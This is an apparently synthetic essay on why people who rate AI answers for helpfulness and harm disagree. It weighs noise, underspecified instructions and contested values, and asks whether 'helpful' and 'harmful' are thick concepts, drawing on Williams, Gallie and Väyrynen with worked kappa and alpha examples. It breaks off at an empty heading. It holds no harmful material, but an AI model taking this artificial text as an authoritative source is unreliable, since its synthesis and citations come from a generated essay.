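# Disagreement between raters about helpful and harmful AI answers, and whether it shows that these are thick concepts

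## Thick concepts, the labels raters give, and how agreement is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge which of their models' answers are helpful and which are harmful. The companies use these judgments to train and test their models. These raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, often disagree, even when they have read the same answer and instructions.

Some of the disagreement between raters surely comes from carelessness, and some comes from vague instructions. Raters may also apply the words "helpful" and "harmful" partly according to their values, so that two careful, well-instructed raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Moral philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick". Whether the raters' disagreement is evidence that "helpful" and "harmful" are thick depends on what makes a concept thick and on how the ratings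 are produced.

### Thick and thin concepts

Someone who calls an action bad condemns it but says almost nothing about what happened. Calling it selfish also tells us that a person put their own interests ahead of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses this contrast to separate thin concepts (good, bad, right, wrong, ought) from thick ones (selfish, cruel, kind, tactful). Forgetting a friend's wedding may be bad, but it needn't be selfish. In a positive example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max says that Jane is courageous, which both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk.

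Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* and gave these concepts two defining features. They are "guided by the world", meaning that whether they apply depends on the facts. For example, a person who faced no risk was not courageous, however much we admire them. They are also "action-guiding", meaning that when one applies, somebody often has a reason to do or avoid something. If a remark would be cruel, that is a reason not to make it. On Williams's account, thin concepts are action-guiding but not guided by the world.

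These marks work better as a description of typical thick concepts than as a test for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral realists, who think there are objective facts about right and wrong, will say that whether "wrong" applies also depends on how the world is. On their view, world-guidance does not separate thick concepts from thin ones.

Philosophers' stock examples of thick concepts are mostly virtues and vices, and "helpful" and "harmful" are less clear cases. "Harmful" does seem to have both marks of a thick concept. An answer can't be harmful unless it damages somebody or risks doing so, and the fact that it is harmful is normally a reason not to give it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a 2026 paper on testing language-model applications, describes harmlessness as avoiding dangerous advice, toxic content, privacy violations and manipulation.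 It thus explains one evaluative word partly with others, since "toxic" and "manipulation" are also evaluative.

But "helpful" and "harmful" may not be thick concepts. A pest controller who says that rat poison is harmful to rats isn't criticizing the poison. "Helpful" may work like "good" in "a good knife", where it means good in one specified respect, and philosophers dispute whether such concepts belong with "cruel" and "kind". On this reading, a clear guide to picking locks is helpful to a burglar whether or not anyone should have written it. Philosophers also dispute whether evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only of its usual use, and their answers affect what disagreement over such a word could show.

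### Where the ratings come from

Developers gather most of these judgments for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps. Raters rank a chatbot's answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people rated the same answer, the developer combines their judgments. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score any answer as the raters would have. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Developers also use human judgments in testing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke bad answers.

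Raters usually compare replies. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater talked with the model, saw two possible replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Training then used which reply the rater preferred, but not how strongly. Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 has two halves. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), raters in the helpfulness half picked the more helpful reply, while raters in the other half tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

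Many people still do this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic describes the work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing in a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas. AI models now supply some of the ratings too, and Lambert notes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems.

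*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual training rule. For each pair in which a rater preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) is the score the reward model assigns to A and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a gap between scores into a probability. Suppose ten raters see the same pair, seven prefer A, and the developer keeps all ten judgments. The total for this pair is smallest when the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. The gap would be the same if all ten raters wavered and each chose A seven times in ten. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a minority firmly disagreed or all the raters were unsure. If the developer takes a majority vote before training, the 70% is lost too, and the pair is recorded only as a preference for A.

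The instructions given to raters vary widely. Coyne contrasts two papers from 2022. In one, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences. They drafted the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the other, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and they did not select workers for agreement. Nvidia's HelpSteer project required raters to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

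Even a long instruction may leave the rater to interpret its key word. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reproduces an instruction for an AI rater to judge whether the reply was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help, with a note that help in a difficult personal situation may involve empathy. This is sensible advice, but it gives the rater three more evaluative words to interpret. Coyne calls a principle like "avoid harmfulness" thin, meaning that it carries hardly any of the developer's own preferences. Williams uses "thin" differently, so an instruction can be thin in Coyne's sense while its central word is thick in Williams's.

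### Three explanations of disagreement

Suppose a user asks a model to plan a five-day water fast. The model provides a plan and advises seeing a doctor first. One rater marks the answer harmful and another doesn't.

Perhaps both raters read the whole answer and know the risks, but disagree about whether helping an adult do something dangerous amounts to harming them. This is *contested content*, where raters understand the word and the case but disagree about what should count as harmful. Or one may have pictured a healthy adult and the other a teenager with an eating disorder, because the instructions didn't specify whom to picture. This is *underspecification*, where the instructions or the case leave a question open and raters settle it differently. Or perhaps one of them was two hundred items into a shift and missed the line about the doctor. This is *noise*, variation through slips,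 haste or chance, and the same rater might answer differently next week. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) traces such random error to causes including fatigue, lapses of attention and limited memory.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement over safety labels in nearly the same way, into value pluralism, policy ambiguity and operational failures. Its example of ambiguity is a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting such language for teaching purposes is allowed. Operational failures include consistent mistakes as well as noise. Many safety datasets show a user's request together with the model's reply but have room for only one label, and a rater instructed to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange instead. That rater would make the same mistake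 again next week, so asking twice would not expose it.

The division matters in practice because each cause has its own remedy. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for operational failures, clearer wording for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include where values differ. They concede that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values, since clarifying a rule often means making a moral choice. The fasting case is an example. A developer who adds "assume the user is a healthy adult" supplies a missing fact, while one who adds "informed adults may take risks with their own bodies" makes a moral choice. Either sentence might get the raters to agree, but after the second their agreement would show only that they can follow a rule. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) settles a different dispute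 by instructing an AI judge to choose the more harmless answer and to consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless.

It is hard to tell whether "helpful" is underspecified or its content is contested. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that the word may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They treat this as a fault in the measuring instrument that a better question would fix, which fits underspecification. But raters may read the word differently *because* they value different things, which would look much more like contested content. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this when they say that helpfulness involves trade-offs that raters weight according to their values. They also point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly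 consistent in a second round of rating.

A rater may also have no view at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave close to random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues think some raters likewise give an answer only because they have to. Such ratings count as noise here, even though the raters weren't tired or careless.

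### Majority labels and perspectivism

For decades, the standard practice has been to collect several labels per item and combine them, by majority vote or averaging, into a single "gold label" that is treated as correct. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), researchers in this tradition tend to attribute disagreement mainly to noise from inexperienced, uninformed or biased raters, and otherwise to confusing, underspecified tasks.

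The statistical models in this tradition make the assumption explicit. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces them to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has a single hidden true label and every rater has their own error rates, and estimates both from the data. The method counts any departure from the true label as error, so it classes a rater who consistently disagrees for good reason as unreliable.

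This view has some basis. Spam and inattention are common on crowdsourcing platforms, and voting reduces the effect of random mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But this calculation applies only if there is a correct label.

Researchers who call themselves perspectivists doubt that there is always a single correct label, and they treat disagreement as information to keep. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which preserves each rater's labels, from strong perspectivism, which builds the disagreement into how developers train and evaluate a model. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that preserving legitimate disagreement is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They criticize the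 major public preference datasets, which collect human choices between AI answers, for either using one rater per item or combining several raters' labels into a consensus label.

Perspectivists tend to doubt that disagreement between raters is just noise, but that doesn't mean they all attribute it to contested content. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why an item may have no true label: the task may be underspecified, or reasonable people who fully understand it may still hold different opinions. Some of the best-known evidence for perspectivism has little to do with values. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement there persisted as more ratings were collected, and noise alone could not account for it. "Follows from" isn't considered a thick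 concept, so evidence that disagreement is more than noise is not enough to show that the concept being rated is thick.

Perspectivists also have a practical problem, because keeping every label means keeping the spam. Fleisig and colleagues mention one remedy: include control items so clear-cut that no reasonable person could disagree about them, and check raters' answers against those.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

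The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters gave the same label. It can be misleading when one label is rare, because two raters who each call almost everything harmless will agree on almost everything, even if they never label the same answer harmful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that occurred with the agreement to expect if each rater had handed out the same proportions of labels at random:

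kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers harmful, and 4 of those answers are the same.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater A: not harmful | 6 | 84 | 90 |
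| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 4 + 84 = 88 answers, or 88%. By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers and "not harmful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each rater instead marked half the answers harmful and they still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

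The raters need not differ between the two cases. Suppose each answer is either harmful or not, and each rater mislabels 6.4% of them, at random and independently. Two such raters agree on 88% of answers whatever the dataset contains. If half the answers are harmful, their kappa is 0.76. If only about 4 in 100 are harmful, each rater marks about 10 in 100 as harmful (nearly all the real cases plus about six false alarms), both raters mark about 4 of the same answers, and kappa falls to 0.33. It is therefore a mistake to compare kappas directly between datasets with different shares of harmful items, such as a set of deliberate provocations and a set of everyday conversations.

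The low figure still reflects real disagreement. In the table, at least one rater marked 16 answers harmful, and both marked 4 of those harmful. These 16 answers matter more for judging whether people share an idea of harm than the 84 that neither rater marked harmful.

Kappa also gives no information about why raters disagree. The table above could result from random mistakes or from two careful raters who firmly disagree about twelve answers. Xu and Jurgens criticize agreement measures of this kind for conflating ambiguity with unreliability. A difference in strictness alone can also lower kappa. If one rater marks 10 of 100 answers harmful and the other marks the same 10 plus 20 milder ones, their kappa is 0.41, even if they rank all 100 identically from mildest to worst and differ only over how severe an answer must be to count as harmful.

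Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items. On an ordered scale, it can also count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Alpha is most similar to Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own proportions. When everyone has rated every item and the labels have no order, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction to the chance term, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains, and the two converge as the number of items grows. In the table above, both raters mark 10 answers, so pooling makes no difference. Both kappas are 0.33, and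 alpha is 0.34. For the raters who mark 10 and 30 answers, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 but alpha is 0.38, and adding items in the same proportions would not close the gap. Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to how rare the harmful answers are.

Whether high agreement is desirable depends on the raters' task. Coyne argues that agreement statistics are a fair check when raters are supposed to apply the developer's standard or detect some fact, because they should then converge. The statistics are inappropriate when the raters stand in for a public with mixed opinions. A panel that represents such a public accurately will have a low kappa, and a developer who removes dissenters to raise it makes the panel less representative.

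## What theories of thick concepts predict about disagreement

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams says that people who have acquired a thick concept can agree on whether it applies to a new situation, and that they often agree spontaneously. People who watch a man kick a sleeping dog for fun, for example, would agree without discussion that it was cruel. Williams's view is closer to the opposite of the premise of a simple argument from disagreement to thickness, which is that people who apply thick words should often disagree because those words carry values and people's values differ.

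Williams accepts that applying a thick concept sometimes takes judgment and comparison, and that some disputes about borderline cases may never end. But he thinks the same is true of any concept that isn't totally precise, and that such disputes can even help to show how the facts control people's use of a word. On this view, raters who disagreed only about borderline answers would be behaving as users of a thick concept do. Wide disagreement about ordinary answers would be some reason to think that "harmful" is thin, or that the raters don't share a concept at all.

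### Sharing a concept and sharing its values

Williams's claim is hard to test because it covers only people who have acquired the concept. If two raters disagree about a plain case, a defender can always reply that one of them hasn't acquired it. Williams also illustrates the claim with an imaginary "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same ethical concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. He admits that this is artificial. A company's raters may have little in common, and their instructions ask them to reflect on the word.

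Williams sees no reason to expect that any neutral description will pick out exactly the acts that "cruel" does. "Knowingly causing pain", for instance, also covers the work of a physiotherapist, who isn't cruel. He therefore rejects the explanation of the agreement that splits "cruel" into a neutral description and an attached note of disapproval, so that people can agree on the description whatever they feel about it. People extend a thick word to new cases by following the interest that gives the word its point, and anyone who wants to predict how they will use it next has to grasp that interest.

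Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, sees a difficulty for Williams. If people must rely on an evaluative perspective to apply a thick concept, the facts alone don't settle where it applies, and anyone who calls judgments that use it objective has to defend the evaluations too. Careful raters who know the same facts might therefore label a new case differently because they disagree about the word's purpose.

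Scanlon's point is about understanding a perspective and letting it guide you, which doesn't require holding its values yourself. Williams explicitly says that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate how a community uses its concept without sharing the community's values. Similarly, a contractor who sees nothing wrong with swearing could learn to apply a company's idea of offensive language. Whether differences in values lead to different labels therefore depends partly on what raters are asked to do. Raters who must apply the developer's standard, as OpenAI's did in 2022, can put their own values aside, but raters left to interpret "harmful" for themselves have no reason to.

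Different societies may also have different thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of "chaste", which belongs to a particular sexual morality, and "noble", which has a point in a certain kind of honour culture. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains that on Williams's view thick concepts help make up the social world people live in, and people can live in more than one kind of social world. The threat of disagreement that nobody can resolve remains, but between societies rather than individuals. This suggests that raters from one community should agree more closely than raters from several, although Williams warns that self-contained cultures are rare.

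According to Moore, someone who abandons the outlook behind a thick concept can still understand it, as a historian might, but can no longer use it to make their own judgments. Suppose two atheists are asked to flag "blasphemous" answers. One flags nothing because he rejects the idea of blasphemy, and the other flags whatever she thinks a believer would. Their labels differ on every answer she flags, even though they may agree about everything in the answers and about religion.

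### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

For some concepts, endless argument may be normal. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life as examples. People who dispute what is democratic can have good evidence and respectable arguments, and still no argument settles the matter. He sets five conditions that define such a concept:

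1. It is "appraisive": it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people judge its worth as a whole.
3. People can rank its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity or contradiction.
4. The achievement is "open": it can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

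Gallie illustrates the conditions with an invented sport similar to skittles. It has no points or referees, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specializes in speed, another in direction, and others in height, swerve or spin. Every bowler needs some of each, so people disagree about which quality matters most. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to persuade everyone else.

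The supporters might be using one word for several different achievements, so Gallie adds two more conditions to distinguish a real contest from this kind of confusion. First, all the parties must derive their use of the word from an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an admired early team. Second, it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

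"Helpful" meets the first four conditions fairly well. When we call an answer helpful, we are usually praising it. The praise covers qualities such as accuracy, completeness, brevity and tone, which people rank differently. What counts as helpful also changes. A list of instructions that seemed helpful when chatbots could only write text may seem inadequate now that they can do the task themselves.

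The other conditions are harder to meet. A rater who works alone through a queue of answers may not know that anyone contests their use of "helpful". It is also unclear whether raters share an exemplar. If one has a reference librarian in mind and another a close friend, they may be using two concepts under one name. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, which could be a dispute over one concept or the use of two. Gallie's conditions would also need adjusting for "harmful", because he wrote them for words of praise.

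### Contestable words that don't evaluate

Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet conditions 2 to 4. If he was right, finding that raters rank the parts of "helpful" differently, in this open-ended way, would be evidence that the word is evaluative. Väyrynen argues in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* that Gallie was wrong.

The argument starts with "painful". Pain varies in intensity and duration, so the word has the internal complexity that condition 2 requires. Whether a day of long, dull pain is more painful than a day of short, sharp pains depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and people can coherently weight them differently, which satisfies condition 3. Nobody can say in advance what new circumstances might change the weighting, which satisfies condition 4. But Väyrynen argues that "painful" is not evaluative in meaning, because someone who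 denies that painful experiences are bad may well be mistaken but needn't have misunderstood the word. So a word can meet conditions 2 to 4 and fail condition 1.

Pain is a slightly awkward example, because some philosophers think that a pain is itself a kind of evaluation. Väyrynen replies that a theory of what pain is need not be a theory of what "painful" means. He also uses the examples "same species" and "money", which avoid the problem because neither is a term of praise or criticism. Biologists have several criteria for whether two organisms belong to the same species, and these can conflict. Coyotes and wolves can interbreed, but we count them as different species. Economists define money by three functions (a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value), and people can weight these differently when they argue about whether something is money.

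These words are contestable because they combine several dimensions, as "democratic" and "courageous" also do. Elsewhere, Väyrynen takes the minority view that even "cruel" and "selfish" aren't evaluative in meaning, but his examples of species and money don't depend on it. If he is right about those examples, principled and persistent disagreement over "harmful" doesn't show whether the word is evaluative or descriptive.

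### Weights and thresholds

Two raters can agree on every feature of two answers and still disagree about which is more helpful. Suppose both give answer 1 a 9 for completeness and a 3 for brevity, and answer 2 a 6 for completeness and an 8 for brevity. Rater A gives completeness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, while rater B gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Completeness | Brevity | Rater A's total (0.8/0.2) | Rater B's total (0.4/0.6) |
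|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Answer 2 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

In a *weighting difference*, two raters see the same features but give them different importance, so rater A prefers answer 1 and rater B prefers answer 2. Neither has made a mistake, and each would probably make the same choice again next week.

The preference flips when the weight on completeness passes 0.625. Two raters with weights of 0.60 and 0.65 would therefore disagree too, even though their weights are almost the same, and either of them might switch on a second reading. But a third answer that scored 9 for completeness and 8 for brevity would beat the other two for anyone who cared at all about both qualities. Differences in weighting should therefore produce disagreement only when each answer is better in some respect.

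If we rename the columns "intensity" and "duration" and let the rows be two illnesses, the arithmetic stays the same, but the raters are now disagreeing about which illness is more painful. This illustrates Väyrynen's point that the pattern of choices is the same whether or not the word is evaluative.

The weights may come from the raters' values or from the situation each rater pictures. If A imagined a student revising for an exam and B imagined someone reading on a phone in the street, giving both raters a sentence about the user might bring their weights together. The disagreement would then be a case of underspecification.

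Values can also affect the weights without being part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen describes an illness with short peaks of intense pain and a chronic one with slightly milder pain. Someone might count the chronic illness as more painful because it disables the patient more. Their concern for patients' lives then affects how they measure pain, but "painful" still doesn't mean "bad". Similarly, finding that ratings of helpfulness varied with raters' values wouldn't prove that "helpful" is evaluative in meaning.

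Oesterling and colleagues apply a similar idea to safety labels. They listed 483 features that a text might contain, such as a reference to ammunition. Software marks which features are present in each text, and a simple model for each rater then learns how that rater combines them to reach "safe" or "unsafe". In one version, each feature gets a weight of zero or more, and a text counts as unsafe when the weights of its features add up to a set threshold. Every rater's model uses the same features, so the researchers attribute differences between the models to how raters weigh and combine them. But a rater who regularly overlooked a feature would also get a low weight for it, so the method can't fully distinguish overlooking a feature from considering it less important.

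These models predict over 80% of the labels that AI raters give. If Williams is right that no neutral description matches a thick concept exactly, even a very long list of neutral features should miss some cases. But the remaining errors aren't evidence for his view, since a crude list or careless raters would also produce errors.

Raters may also differ over how much is enough for a word to apply. Calling someone selfish means at least that they put their own interests ahead of a greater benefit to others, but the word's meaning doesn't specify how much greater the benefit must be, as Väyrynen points out in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*. Most people don't think it selfish to spend £100 on shoes when the money could have gone to famine relief, but a shopper can sensibly wonder whether it is. The meaning of a purely descriptive word like "tall" doesn't specify a threshold either,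 since a height that counts as tall among ballerinas doesn't count as tall among basketball players.

*DisaBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models for harms to disabled people, contains what looks like a good example of a *threshold difference*, in which raters order items alike but draw the line for "harmful" at different points. Four raters scored prompts for harmfulness, and their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation concerns whole categories, though, so the raters may still have ordered individual prompts differently.

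### Disputes that set a standard

Some disagreements over a word are negotiations about the standard for applying it. Suppose one person at a cooking contest calls a curry spicy and another says it isn't spicy at all. Väyrynen suggests there may be no existing standard for either of them to get wrong. The second speaker is proposing a standard, and wants more spice in the curry. Such disputes can matter a great deal. If a hospital is short of pain relief, deciding which ailments count as more painful may also determine which patients get help first.

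Raters and developers negotiate in this sense when they settle edge cases together, as OpenAI's did in their shared chat room. If they agree afterwards, that doesn't show what "harmful" meant before, because they may have only just fixed its meaning. Raters who never speak to each other can't negotiate, so their disagreement doesn't show that they couldn't reach a standard. A standard that people agree on can also be a bad one. Väyrynen notes that two people discussing international development might agree that a thousand spare dollars makes someone rich, and outsiders could still criticize them for using that standard.

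Väyrynen distinguishes four kinds of dispute that can underlie a moral disagreement, and two raters could have any of them about the same answer. They might disagree about how strict to be on this project, about whether the word "harmful" covers mere offence, or about what harm is, for instance whether it always involves making someone worse off. Or they might agree on all of that and disagree about which features make this answer harmful. In each case, the dataset records only that one rater marked the answer harmful and the other didn't.

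Väyrynen also doubts a more ambitious argument, which draws conclusions about what words mean from how people disagree. John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, have incompatible criteria for a just distribution, yet they seem to be arguing about the same thing. Some philosophers infer that they must share an evaluative idea of justice, on which a just distribution is one with whatever features make distributions good in a certain way. But Thrasymachus despises justice, and he still seems to disagree with its admirers about what it is. So people can apparently argue about the same thing even if they use different criteria for it and don't all approve of it.

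How people use a word is also an imperfect guide to what they think it applies to. They may withhold a word they believe is accurate because it would mislead or be out of place. For example, a rater might think that a frank account of a drug's side effects could frighten some patients into stopping treatment, and is in that sense harmful. She might still mark it harmless because she knows the developer trains the model to avoid whatever she marks harmful.

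### Whether "harmful", "safe" and "helpful" are evaluative

Disagreement can't settle whether these words evaluate, so philosophers have to argue for it in other ways. Joseph Raz thought that harm is evaluative by definition. In a passage that Tahzib quotes in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, he writes that "causing harm" entails "by its very meaning that the action is prima facie wrong", that is, wrong unless something outweighs it. On his account, we can harm people without leaving them worse off than before, by denying them what we owe them, so saying what is harmful requires a theory of what people owe each other.

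Others define harm without any moral theory. On one common account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Tahzib sorts philosophers by whether their definition of harm depends on moral commitments, and by whether it is systematic or a collection of separate maxims and intuitions. One such maxim is that a person who consents suffers no injury. Two raters with respectable definitions of harm could therefore disagree about an answer that gives an adult a plan for a five-day water fast. A rater who accepted the maxim might decide that the plan cannot harm an adult who asked for it, while a rater who compared the adult's health with and without the plan might mark the answer harmful.

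Raz's claim about meaning doesn't fit every use of "harmful", since rat poison is harmful to rats even if nobody has done wrong. Even if Raz is right about causing harm to people, his account may make harm evaluative without making it thick. He says harm gets its specific meaning from the moral theory around it. Scanlon thinks a concept is thin mainly because its ethical idea is abstract and relatively empty, and a concept that needs a theory to supply its content looks thin by that standard.

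Developers often label answers "safe" or "unsafe" instead. The philosopher Niklas Möller has argued that risk and safety are thick concepts. According to a project summary by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, he holds that nobody can reduce them to descriptive concepts alone. His opponents include risk researchers who treat risk as an objective property. Möller's view has some appeal for AI answers. Two raters could agree that one reader in a million will injure himself by following some instructions and still disagree about whether the instructions are safe, because they accept different levels of risk. But Väyrynen's point applies here too, since "tall" also needs a threshold and isn't evaluative.

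Some critics of current AI training say instead that "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", the three aims that Anthropic's researchers popularized, are thin concepts, meaning that they are formal, universal and cut off from the particular practices that give ethical life its content. But the working definitions are partly descriptive, which is evidence against this view. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes them as follows: a helpful assistant answers non-harmful questions concisely and asks relevant follow-up questions, while a harmless one doesn't cause offence or give dangerous assistance. Someone could check a transcript for follow-up questions without any moral theory.

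The critics have a better case when we look at how the terms relate to each other. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which set out the three aims, points out that helpfulness and harmlessness can amount to the same thing. If being harmed is never in a person's best interest, and failing to do something in their best interest always harms them, then the most helpful answer is also the least harmful one. Both words then mean roughly "in the person's best interest", which is a very thin concept. The researchers kept the two terms separate for practical purposes because they found it easier to distinguish actively doing harm from withholding a benefit. Much of the descriptive content of "harmful" may therefore come from how a particular project separates the two terms.

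The critics' objections may also apply only to a simplified version of a concept. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that current worries about training AI systems to be honest come from an overly thin notion of honesty, and proposes a richer one based on trust and cooperation in conversation. Raters given a one-line definition of "helpful" or "harmless" probably fill it in with whatever richer notion they already have.

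### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of disagreement do make different predictions, although few of them are decisive alone.

| Evidence | Noise | Underspecification | Contested content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings | Raters often change their answers. | Raters who fill the gap the same way each time are stable; others change. | Raters mostly repeat their answers, except on close calls. |
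| Fuller instructions | Little changes, unless confusing wording caused the slips. | Disagreement falls once the instructions supply the missing fact or rule. | Added facts leave disagreement in place; a ruling on the values removes it if raters obey. |
| Rater groups | Groups differ only if one is more careless or less skilled. | Groups may picture different situations, and the gap closes once the instructions specify one. | Groups with different values differ consistently, even about the same specified case. |
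| Discussion | Raters notice their slips and correct them. | Raters discover that they had different cases or rules in mind, and converge. | Raters understand each other and may still disagree. |
| Stated reasons | Raters give no clear reason, or admit a mistake. | Raters cite different assumptions about the user or the rules. | Raters cite the same facts and rank them differently. |

Discussion is an especially uncertain test, because people can change each other's minds about values. Scanlon reports Williams's view that a good adviser can help someone discover that a course of action would be cowardly, or a betrayal. Similarly, one rater might help another see that a cheerful reply to a widow was cruel. The two would then agree, although they had disagreed about what matters and not because one of them lacked a fact.

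The reasons raters give have a different weakness. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may invent a justification afterwards. A rater who marked an answer harmful on a vague impression might later explain the label by saying the answer disrespected vulnerable users, and a mistake would then look like a difference in values.

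Even a clear result in favour of contested content wouldn't show that the concept is thick. "Wrong" is a thin concept, yet people hold firm and opposing views about what is wrong, and Väyrynen's argument implies that they could do the same with "painful".

If "harmful" is thick, raters who share a community and see the same facts should agree firmly about clear examples and disagree more as cases become less clear. Persistent disagreement about the clear examples would count against thickness, but agreement would be only weak evidence for it, since "wrong" is a thin concept and people also agree about many clear cases of wrongdoing. Williams grants that some vague moral beliefs, such as that killing someone requires a special reason, are universal.

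It would be more informative to ask raters both whether an answer is harmful and whether the model should have given it. If "harmful" is thin and means only that an answer is bad to give, the two labels should nearly always agree. A rater who regularly marked answers as harmful but right to give, perhaps because an adult had asked for the information, would be using "harmful" to mean something more specific than an overall verdict.

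Researchers could also compare broad labels with narrower ones. The raters for *DisaBench* agreed more on which disability a prompt concerned (an alpha of 0.86) than on how harmful it was (0.63). When they labelled the models' responses harmful or safe, the average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). This fits the idea that people agree about harm when it has definite descriptive content. Whether sympathy harms a disabled person depends more on one's view of respect. But the raters applied the same broad label in every category, and kappa also drops when harmful responses are rare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a narrower word.

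A better experiment would have the same raters judge the same answers with several words, including "demeaning" for thick concepts and "bad" for thin ones. If the extra descriptive content of thick concepts leads people to apply them more similarly, raters should agree more often on "demeaning" than on "bad". The experiment would also need a word like "complicated", which has several dimensions but isn't obviously evaluative. If raters disagreed about "complicated" as firmly and consistently as they did about "demeaning", the number of dimensions might explain both results without any appeal to evaluation.

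## Agreement figures published with preference and safety datasets

Researchers often publish how well their raters agreed, though they rarely collect ratings to find out what kind of concept "harmful" is. A few also had people apply several labels to the same answers. Three projects give an idea of the range of agreement. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a way to make models both safe and helpful, had three crowdworkers judge which of two answers was more helpful, with ties allowed, and reports a kappa of 0.48 over 50 pairs. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had raters score the harmfulness of users' prompts on a four-point scale, and reports a kappa of 0.55 after reducing the scale to two classes. Raters for *HarmThoughts* (2026) looked for particular kinds of harmful behaviour in single sentences of a model's reasoning, and two groups of four reached 0.74 and 0.80.

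### Filtering

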